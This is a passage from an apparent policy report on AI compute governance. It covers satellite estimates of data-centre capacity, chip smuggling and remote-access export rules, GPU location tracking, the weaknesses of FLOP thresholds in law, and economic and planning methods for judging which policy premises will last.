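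On the same assumptions, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about 1.24 gigawatts of IT power, plus power for cooling. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's remark, on the same page, that today's largest data centres are only approaching a gigawatt. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) gives a lower Epoch AI figure for early November, 1.11 million, which is more consistent with that remark. The two figures differ by a factor of 1.35, so the size of even the best-known site is uncertain by about a third.

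Satellite images have still proved more reliable than the owner's claims. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reported that Epoch AI had found cooling for only about 350 megawatts and did not expect the site to reach a gigawatt until May. By the arithmetic above, 350 megawatts would run at most about 170,000 of the 550,000 chips at full power.

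The number of H100-equivalents per kilowatt depends heavily on the chip. Besides the hypothetical site, the table includes two sites from the same database, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger (Inner Mongolia) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 0.48 |
| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 0.84 |
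| Hypothetical site full of GB200s | 1,000 MW | 1.21 million | 1.21 |

An observer who knew a site's power but guessed the wrong chip could therefore be off by a factor of 2.5. When the owner has not disclosed the chips, Epoch AI uses sales records to infer which chips a site has.

Horinger also shows that the method works in China, where permits are harder to find. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI checked its cooling estimate against the site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overheads would bring 170 megawatts of IT power to 238 megawatts for the whole site, close to the generators' 230.

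### What the satellites miss

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had put the first 13 sites at about 15 per cent. Much of the remainder is probably in data centres below 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. The capacity of Amazon's standard buildings is also hard to estimate, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside. But Epoch AI searched for the biggest sites first, and *Largest AI Data Center* argues that there are unlikely to be many larger than those already identified.

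Whether this coverage is good enough depends on what a government wants to find. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, would take 90 days on about 18,600 H100-equivalents running at 35 per cent of their rated speed. The same run would need about 7,300 GB200s and 15 megawatts of IT power. A run that American officials considered exceptional in 2023 now fits in a building that outside researchers could easily overlook. But frontier developers have moved to much larger sites. Those at gigawatt scale take about two years to build, so observers usually have plenty of warning.

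Frontier training runs can therefore still be detected, but not every run above a fixed number of FLOP can. Sastry and colleagues noted that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so inference can be detected only when a developer serves a great many users from one place.

### Does spreading a training run hide it?

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that detection would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many data centres. The main obstacle to this is communication, because in ordinary training all the chips combine their proposed adjustments to the model's weights after every step. For a model with 700 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of adjustments is 1.4 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second would take almost two minutes to carry it, leaving the chips idle in the meantime.

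Developers can install much faster connections between a few large sites, and Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Developers can also let each site train alone for many steps before combining the results. If the sites combined them every 500 steps, the two minutes would average less than a quarter of a second per step. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

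China has built a network that might suit this kind of training. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that the network opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities and reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor, and the efficiency figure is not an independent measurement. The figure also does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network, and connecting data centres in different cities does not hide them.

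A training run spread over a few large sites is still easy to spot, but spreading it over many small ones could hide the buildings. A developer could in principle divide the 1.24 gigawatts of the Colossus 2 example among 124 sites of 10 megawatts, and Epoch AI would probably miss most of them. The developer would still need some 594,000 chips. The hardware would cost about $32 billion at Epoch AI's average of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, and few companies could supply it. Spreading training over many small sites therefore makes satellite images less useful at frontier scale and sales records more important.

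### What outsiders can still count

Sastry and colleagues distinguished between measuring hardware and measuring how much compute went into a model. Hardware can still be counted. Epoch AI compiled its worldwide total of AI compute from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The method works equally well whether chips are used for training or inference, because it counts them the same way.

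A developer can count the FLOP in its own training run just as easily, since it knows how many chips it used and for how long. Outsiders used to know the total too, because developers published it. OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020, but left GPT-4's out of its technical report in 2023. Sastry and colleagues cited GPT-4 as a sign that leading developers would become more secretive, and OpenAI has not published the figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 either.

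Without disclosure, outsiders can use the hardware only to estimate an upper limit on the computing used to train a model. If all of Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents worked on one model for 90 days at 35 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁷ operations. The real run might use anywhere from a tenth of the chips to all of them and last from one month to six, so the highest estimate would be 60 times the lowest. Outsiders often don't know which company is using a data centre, because rental agreements are secret.

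A government can fill the gap by requiring developers to report. The executive order did this in the United States until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Chips can still be counted. So can the computing used in a training run, but officials now have to ask the developer for the number. Inference is harder to total for a single model because it continues for as long as people use the model and may run on many companies' computers.

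### How many chips reached China?

Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This estimate is very uncertain, and the documented cases are smaller. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), American prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. No court has ruled on the allegations.

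Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the non-profit C4ADS identified only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia counted every one of its GPUs there.

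Epoch AI's cost figures imply that servers and network equipment cost about $21,500 per H100-equivalent at a site full of GB200s. At that price, $510 million buys roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents and $4.6 billion buys 214,000. Older chips cost more for the same capacity, so the real totals were probably lower. Even if every Megaspeed purchase had gone to China, the two totals combined would fall short of Epoch AI's lower estimate, so that estimate must include substantial capacity that nobody has publicly traced.

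How much smuggling matters depends on whether the controls are meant to keep China behind the United States or below a fixed level. At the upper estimate, the smuggled chips would roughly equal Colossus 2 in total compute, but they would be spread among many owners, so they would not give any Chinese developer as much compute as a leading American one. But a single developer with all $510 million worth of servers in the prosecutors' case could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two to four months.

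### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can use American chips without owning them by renting access from cloud companies. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* observed that there were no limits on how much a customer could rent, even for chips more advanced than China could legally buy. Nobody outside the cloud companies knew how much Chinese customers were using. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't find out without some form of "know your customer" rule.

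Rented compute is excludable in Sastry and colleagues' technical sense, because the owner can cut off a customer at any time. But the owner has no commercial reason to do so unless a government requires it. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no chips, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

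### The November 2026 rule

The department changed its position on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same requirement applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

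The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750. Running at 35 per cent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need six years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Data centres that share workloads count as one, so a developer could not avoid the limit by spreading a training run over several linked sites.

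The same capacity is much more useful for inference. If a copy of a model needs a few dozen chips, 758 H100s could run about twenty copies, each serving many people. Serving tens of millions of users would still take far more than the limit allows. Commercial recommender systems are exempt.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they send monthly reports of the chips, their quantity and their users, which will give the department a count it lacked. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence. In July 2025, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described an early draft that covered only those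 two countries, so buyers had sixteen months' notice.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, because the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently assuming it lacked that authority. A Reuters report in The Standard listed the bill among the proposals before Congress at the start of December.

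Computing for large-scale training can still be withheld, though in a changed form. The United States can make frontier training slower and more expensive for a Chinese developer, but to do so it has to control the use of chips abroad as well as their sale. Computing for inference can be withheld only at large scale, because small quantities of chips are hard to restrict and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on whatever hardware they have.

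### Where is the chip?

Location tracking could help detect diversion. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion or an indirect cable could also have caused the delay. The chip must also identify itself with a cryptographic key that only it holds, or the reply shows only that some computer is nearby.

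Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, a program that chip owners install. It reports the chips' condition and location to a service Nvidia runs. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that it can't disable a chip, and that smugglers could decline to use it while it remained voluntary. In early November, Nvidia began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips.

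On 30 November Nvidia went further, saying it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. It also promised physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Eastland notes that an industry group including Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The announcement came just before Huang testified to Congress, which was considering the Chip Security Act.

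Nvidia has not announced a start date, penalties for refusing, or details of how it will verify locations. The software covers a little over 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if all of them were GB200s, they would equal only about 250,000 H100s, less than 2 per cent of the world's total in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Inspectors would also need to know which chips should be reporting, because the only sign of a diverted chip would probably be that it had stopped reporting.

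TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. The program also can't establish who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia, the GPU is still where its owner says it is, so enforcing the limit on rented compute will depend on the cloud companies' customer records.

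## Which premises from the same years failed, and how did they differ?

The clearest failure is the premise that a fixed number of training FLOP identifies the dangerous models. Two other failed premises are that a model's capability is settled when its training ends and that one company designs nearly all AI chips. For each of the three, another premise on the same subject held up.

| Subject | Held | Failed or weakened |
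|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | It needs scarce hardware | A fixed number of training FLOP marks the dangerous models |
| Compute and capability | Computing power drives capability | Capability is settled when training ends |
| Chip supply | It is concentrated | One design firm supplies nearly all AI chips |

The claims on the right depended on how companies built models and bought chips in about 2023, while those on the left depend on factories and capital, which change more slowly. That probably explains part of the pattern, but the claims on the left are also vaguer and so harder to refute.

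### Thresholds in law

With a training-compute threshold, a regulator doesn't have to judge every model. A developer can calculate the training FLOP from its chips and schedule before training starts, and a model below the threshold needs no further attention.

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that providers of these models must evaluate them, among other duties. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order, but three states have since put the 10²⁶ threshold into law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

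| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Law; number unchanged as of July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Signed in July 2026; yearly independent audits start in 2028 |

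Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from November 2026, gives the dates for New York and for the Illinois audits. Congress had not passed any of the federal proposals by then. The Trump administration's scheme for frontier models is voluntary and has no FLOP figure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers.

California twice considered making its definition adjustable. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its definition of a "covered model" every year, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" to keep up with the technology. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, and also excluded all models below the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly's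 analysis, so changing the threshold now takes new legislation.

The California Legislature (2025) acknowledged in the law itself that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that it might then have to legislate again.

### Why one number stopped working

A fixed compute threshold can mark a level of capability or the leading developers. One number can do both when a government first adopts it, but not for long. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a cautious rate among published estimates. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach in October 2023 would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. But if frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, the threshold would have to rise to 1.25 × 10²⁸ in those three years to stay as selective, more than 3,000 times the other figure.

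According to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a Chinese newswire item, Anthropic said in early December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders can't check this. If it is true, three states' compute thresholds exclude some of the models they most wanted to cover.

Others complain that the European number is too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a federal bill that would also set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and he says Anthropic wrote it. He puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times the bill's threshold, and thinks the bill would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI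 Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks and Anthropic oppose each other in a political argument, but both could be right about the training compute figures. If so, models near the frontier differ at least tenfold in training compute, and any threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ separates models that a regulator would want to treat alike.

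The practical damage in California is limited for now. Under SB 53, anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anthropic is probably covered, since "most" suggests that at least one of its models was above the threshold. But the law requires a transparency report before release only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold without one. The law would not cover a developer that reached the same capability without crossing 10²⁶ FLOP.

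### Hooker's critique and the first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024, before reasoning models appeared. She argued that the link between compute and risk is poorly understood and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold written into law would be "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her. The paper adds that developers can stay under a threshold and still match the capability of models above it by using distillation or reusing existing models.

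Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see training compute as an initial filter that regulators can use to identify models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests come afterwards, so they call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided". They accept that compute thresholds need updating and are only one tool among many, and they suggest a possible successor, "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms.

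Hooker's objection is strongest against a law that treats the compute threshold as a measure of risk, which Heim and Koessler, who defend the threshold as a first filter, don't want either. But a first filter works only if it lets few dangerous models through. Their defence therefore favours a low threshold, because extra models above it only add some paperwork, while a dangerous model below it gets no scrutiny. A low threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the yearly additions still increasing. The forecast that Mondaq cites, of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, is broadly consistent with this.

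A regulator could examine 165 models if the first check were cheap. Illinois-style audits for all of them would be another matter.

California's expert working group proposed a different solution in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes it as a set of adaptive criteria, including benchmark performance and the number of commercial users. The legislature cited the report a few months later but kept a fixed FLOP figure, probably because a company can't know in advance how its model will perform on a benchmark or how many people will use it.

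The fixed number has therefore failed as a marker of danger. The claim that a very large training run deserves a closer look has held, as long as nobody takes it to mean that smaller runs are safe.

The premise about scarce hardware held through the same change. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than 2 per cent of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Even if Anthropic's best models now need only a run of that size, it still uses an enormous amount of hardware for experiments, other models and customers. Better methods have made a single training run a poor measure of a developer, but they haven't let anyone reach the frontier with a few thousand chips.

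### Is capability settled when training ends?

Few early writers defended this premise openly, but it is implicit in any rule that counts only training operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes governments' current approach to compute governance as "a governance of training".

Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that longer inference threatens the whole approach of regulating models by training compute. If a user can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, a model trained below the threshold may perform as well as one above it.

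Adding inference to the total would not repair the threshold, because the amounts are too different. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a typical answer of 1,000 tokens. A question given 100,000 times as much compute uses 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about an hour's work for a server with eight H100s at 35 per cent of their rated speed. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take half a million such questions. A single extremely hard question therefore hardly changes the total, while the sum of all inference mostly measures how popular the model is. Ord's own objection is that a combined threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, which makes the rule harder to write and enforce.

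He also described a limit to his argument. Performance tends to level off as inference increases, and getting past each plateau takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. Training therefore still limits how much a user can gain from longer inference, even though it no longer determines how capable the model is.

Ord suggested that lawmakers might keep the 10²⁶ threshold for pre-training and add a lower one for some other systems. The obvious candidates are models trained to reason at length, since they make the best use of extra inference. The lower threshold would cover more of the models lawmakers want to regulate, but it would be another fixed number tied to a current method.

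Capability can also change through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, an amount 100 H100s could perform in about seventeen days. Many organizations could afford this if they had the weights, and it would not trigger any existing threshold.

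*Beyond Training* finds that the literature now favours thresholds as a pre-screen, with separate rules for inference. It sorts possible mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to working. It criticises engineers for proposing ways to verify inference without saying what policy those methods would serve, and policy writers for proposing duties without saying how anyone would check them.

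A panel that Newsom convened in autumn 2026 has recommended one such duty. Developers would have to tell the state how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Much of that compute would go to inference by models that write code and run experiments. The duty needs no threshold because developers would only have to report the amount.

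The related premise that computing power drives capability still held, because it didn't specify when the computing takes place. The gains from longer inference even support it. But a critic could fairly attribute its survival to vague wording, which covered a change that hardly anyone had planned for.

### One chip designer or several?

Nvidia supplied 65.5 per cent of the AI computing capacity shipped at the end of 2025, so one firm does not supply nearly all of it. Supply is still concentrated, since Nvidia and Google together supplied 87 per cent.

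This is the weakest of the three failures. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90 per cent, but that figure covered only GPUs, a market Nvidia still dominates. The claim about all AI chips may therefore already have been an exaggeration at the time.

A government that relied on Nvidia alone to track AI chips would miss more than a third of new capacity. Nvidia's position was easier to challenge than that of TSMC, which manufactures its chips. Google and Amazon could design their own chips and have TSMC make them, but a rival to TSMC needs factories and years of practice in running them.

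### What made the difference?

The failed claims all relied on proxies. They used training FLOP as a proxy for danger, the end of training for the point when capability stops changing, and Nvidia's share of GPUs for its share of AI chips. A proxy is useful while it tracks what it represents, but one change of method can make it unreliable. Reasoning models made the first two proxies unreliable, and in-house chips did the same to the third.

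The premises that held up mostly describe a direction or a ranking, and they depend on things that take years to change. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and ASML needed well over a decade to make EUV commercially useful.

The premises that lasted therefore differ from those that failed in both their wording and the support behind them, and the three pairs can't show which difference matters more. Some other claims from the period combine wording and support in different ways.

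| | Rests on factories, capital and lead times | Rests on a current method |
|---|---|---|
| States a direction or ranking | Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers: held | Developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models: overturned in 2022 |
| Fixes a number | ASML makes all commercial EUV machines: held | 10²⁶ FLOP marks the dangerous models: failed |

The claim about larger models, which comes from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice, gave only a direction, yet Chinchilla refuted it. The claim about ASML gives an exact number that hasn't changed. These examples suggest that what a claim rests on matters more than how precise it is. But ASML's monopoly is a special case. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 59 to 72.5 per cent, so even numbers about factories usually go out of date.

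Premises based on slow-changing economic facts can fail too. Lohn and Musser reasoned from the cost of hardware in 2022 and underestimated how much growth was affordable.

### A small sample, chosen afterwards

Three pairs are a small sample. If both premises in each pair had been equally likely to be the one that failed, the more specific one would have had a one in eight chance of failing all three times. The pairs also overlap, because longer inference weakened both the FLOP threshold and the idea that training determines capability. With only two independent pairs, that chance rises to one in four.

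Even those odds are too generous, since anyone who picks pairs in December 2026 already knows which claims failed. The third pair is also flawed because its general claim could never have failed before its specific one. If one firm supplies nearly all AI chips, chip supply must be concentrated.

Forecasts made at the time are better evidence, because the forecasters couldn't know the result. Hooker and Heim and colleagues, the latter supporters of compute governance, warned about thresholds in 2024. Other warnings from those years were less accurate, including Carey's 2018 warning about cost and claims in late 2024 that returns to pre-training were shrinking. Contemporary critics were right about fixed thresholds and mostly too pessimistic about cost and scaling, which fits the pattern in the pairs.

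### Could the survivors have failed?

"A few firms" and "most of the computing power" are vague enough to fit many outcomes. A premise's durability shows nothing if no evidence could have refuted it, so the report should identify, for each durable premise, an observation that would have counted against it by 2026.

| Premise | Observation that would have refuted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
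| A few firms hold most of the computing power | The five hyperscalers own less than half of the world's AI compute | They owned about 71 per cent at the end of 2025 |
| Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers | A second company sells commercial EUV machines, or China makes competitive AI chips in quantity without foreign lithography machines | Neither |
| Frontier training keeps getting more expensive | Leading developers spend less on R&D compute for two years while their models keep improving | OpenAI's spending almost certainly rose |
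| More compute yields more capable AI | A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute has the most capable model for a year | Chinese developers with less compute stayed months behind |
| Outsiders can see, count and withhold large amounts of compute | A leading model turns out to come from a huge site that nobody outside had noticed, or a Chinese developer obtains as many advanced American chips as OpenAI uses | No known case |

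Some of these outcomes could plausibly have happened. Neoclouds grew quickly enough that the hyperscalers might have lost their majority, and the low training cost DeepSeek reported in late 2024 led many people to think compute no longer mattered much.

Whether the premise about rising costs held depends on how it is worded. If the premise were that each new leading model needs a more expensive final training run, GPT-5 would probably have disproved it in August 2025. Early writers rarely distinguished the cost of one run from a developer's total spending, so judging the premise by total spending interprets their claim generously.

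The test for visibility is the weakest, because a site that nobody noticed would not appear in anyone's records. Epoch AI's database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence about the rest. The claim about withholding compute is easier to check, since a Chinese developer with as much computing power as OpenAI would probably have produced comparable models.

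## How can a lasting premise be told from one tied to a passing technique?

An official has to rely on a premise before knowing whether it will last, so comparing premises after they have held or failed is of limited use. Economists and military planners worked on how to judge premises in advance long before AI. The economist Trygve Haavelmo asked which relationships survive when other parts of a system change, and another economist, Robert Lucas, explained why some fail once a government tries to exploit them. At RAND, a research institute, James Dewar and his colleagues developed a way to check the assumptions behind a plan.

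### Relations that survive change elsewhere

Haavelmo wanted to know why relations that fitted past economic data so often broke down with new data. In 1944 he compared such relations to one found by testing a car on a flat, dry road. A driver could measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal, and use the result to drive at any chosen speed. But this relation might fail as soon as some working part of the car changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo said that those laws have a high degree of autonomy and that the pedal relation has very little.

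He imagined all the ways an economy might plausibly work, and called a relation more autonomous the more of them it would hold in. A relation with little autonomy can still last for years if nothing happens to upset it, so a long record does not prove that a relation is autonomous.

A claim that depends on several others is never more likely to last than any one of them, and is usually less likely. The claim that 10²⁶ training FLOP marks a dangerous model depended on at least three others: capability rises with training compute, the training compute needed for a given capability stays the same, and users give models about the same computing time per question. If each of these three had a 90 per cent chance of remaining true through any given year, independently of the others, the combined claim would have a 73 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 39 per cent chance of lasting three.

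Haavelmo also separated a factor's potential influence (how much the result would change if the factor changed) from its factual influence (how much of the variation in the data comes from it). Inference compute always had a large potential influence on capability. But developers varied it little before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so its factual influence was small. Someone studying the models of 2020 to 2023 could have left it out and still explained the data well. Haavelmo warned that researchers who find a simple relation in their data may be tempted to discard the parts of a theory that would have explained a later break in that relation.

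### Relations that fail when policy uses them

A car does not react when someone measures it, but companies and states react to policy. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this argument about the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to fall and output to rise when inflation is high. In his model, a seller sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell how much of the rise is general inflation. It mistakes some of the inflation for extra demand and produces more. Averaged over all sellers, the result is:

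output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation), with θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

β measures how readily sellers change their output. θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they put down to demand for their own product. It depends on τ², the variance of relative prices, and σ², the variance of the general price level around what sellers expected.

Suppose that θβ is 0.5 and everyone expects 2 per cent inflation. A rise to 4 per cent then lifts output by 1 per cent. The gain disappears once sellers expect 4 per cent, so keeping inflation there would not raise output permanently. A government could wrongly conclude that it would, even from years of accurate data, because the data came from a time when sellers expected 2 per cent. If the new policy also makes prices less predictable, σ² rises and θ falls, so even unexpected inflation has less effect on output.

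Lucas expected the parameter β to be fairly stable because it depends on technology and tastes. A speaker in a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* made the related point that an underlying parameter, rather than the relation observed under the old economic regime, may carry over to a new one.

The chip controls provide examples of both. The number of machines Chinese factories buy from ASML depends on what they expect Washington to do next, and purchases jumped after American officials promised yearly reviews. The time a new company would need to learn to make EUV mirrors depends much less on anyone's expectations. It is therefore safer to base a policy on what a rival can't do than on what it has so far chosen not to do.

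Keynesian economists questioned whether Lucas's argument explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. The argument gives officials a reason to check how people will respond to a policy, but it doesn't prove that every premise fails when a policy relies on it.

### Assumptions that carry the load

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method RAND developed for US Army planners who were looking up to 30 years ahead. Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan, including those that nobody wrote down. Eight of the 23 assumptions they found behind one Army concept were unstated. They then look for those that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the planning period. The length of that period matters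 because every assumption is vulnerable given unlimited time.

Dewar, in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls important assumptions "load-bearing". The American chip controls of October 2022 rested on an unstated one, that Chinese companies couldn't rent abroad the chips they were barred from buying. If they could, restricting purchases wouldn't limit their computing power. Cloud companies already rented out chips, so the assumption was vulnerable from the start. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule to address it until November 2026.

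For each such assumption, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would indicate that it is weakening. They may also take shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. A ban on servicing Chinese lithography machines would be a shaping action. Drafting a rule on rented chips in 2022, before many Chinese companies needed to rent them, would have been a hedging action.

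A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues made vague worries concrete by asking 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to say what the Army should now be doing. Before answering, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. An official who woke up in 2035 and wanted to know whether the chip controls still made sense might first ask whether any Chinese factory sold chips made with a Chinese EUV machine.

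### Six questions for a premise

These ideas, together with the record of the early premises, suggest six questions to ask before relying on a premise.

| Question | Answer that suggests a lasting premise | Answer that suggests a passing one |
|---|---|---|
| What mechanism keeps it true, and how long would that take to replace? | Physical limits, factories or skills that take many years to build | A method, price or contract that can change within a year or two |
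| Would it survive a new training method? | Yes, because any likely method needs the same thing | Only while the present method leads |
| Does it survive being used by policy? | Rivals can't get round it even when they want to | They can, and the policy gives them a reason |
| Is it a direction, a ranking or a fixed number? | A direction, or a ranking with a wide margin | A number taken from current models |
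| Who gains by breaking it, and what would they need? | Several difficult things at once | One thing that they can buy or copy |
| What early sign would show it failing? | Something visible years ahead | Only the failure itself |

Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer can be enough to show that a premise won't last. A premise that needs several conditions fails when any one of them fails. By contrast, a premise that rests on a rival's obstacles stays true until the rival has overcome them all. If a rival has a 70 per cent chance of overcoming each of five obstacles by 2032, and the chances are independent, it has only a 17 per cent chance of overcoming all five. The real chance would be higher, because the same money and engineers help with several obstacles.

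The answers also depend on judgement. Haavelmo called the search for autonomous relations an art, because an equation alone does not show how reality would behave if something else changed.

### Does electric power limit AI growth?

This premise could mean that power delays individual data centres, or that power is the scarcest input for the whole industry. The evidence for the first meaning is much better.

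*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites figures from the property company JLL showing that the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most markets, but the average wait for power is four years. The wait varies by state, and AI developers can look for places where it is shorter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Getting from the start of construction to a full gigawatt takes about 2.1 years. Among the sites that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time ranged from 1 year, which xAI projected for Colossus 2, to 3.6 years.

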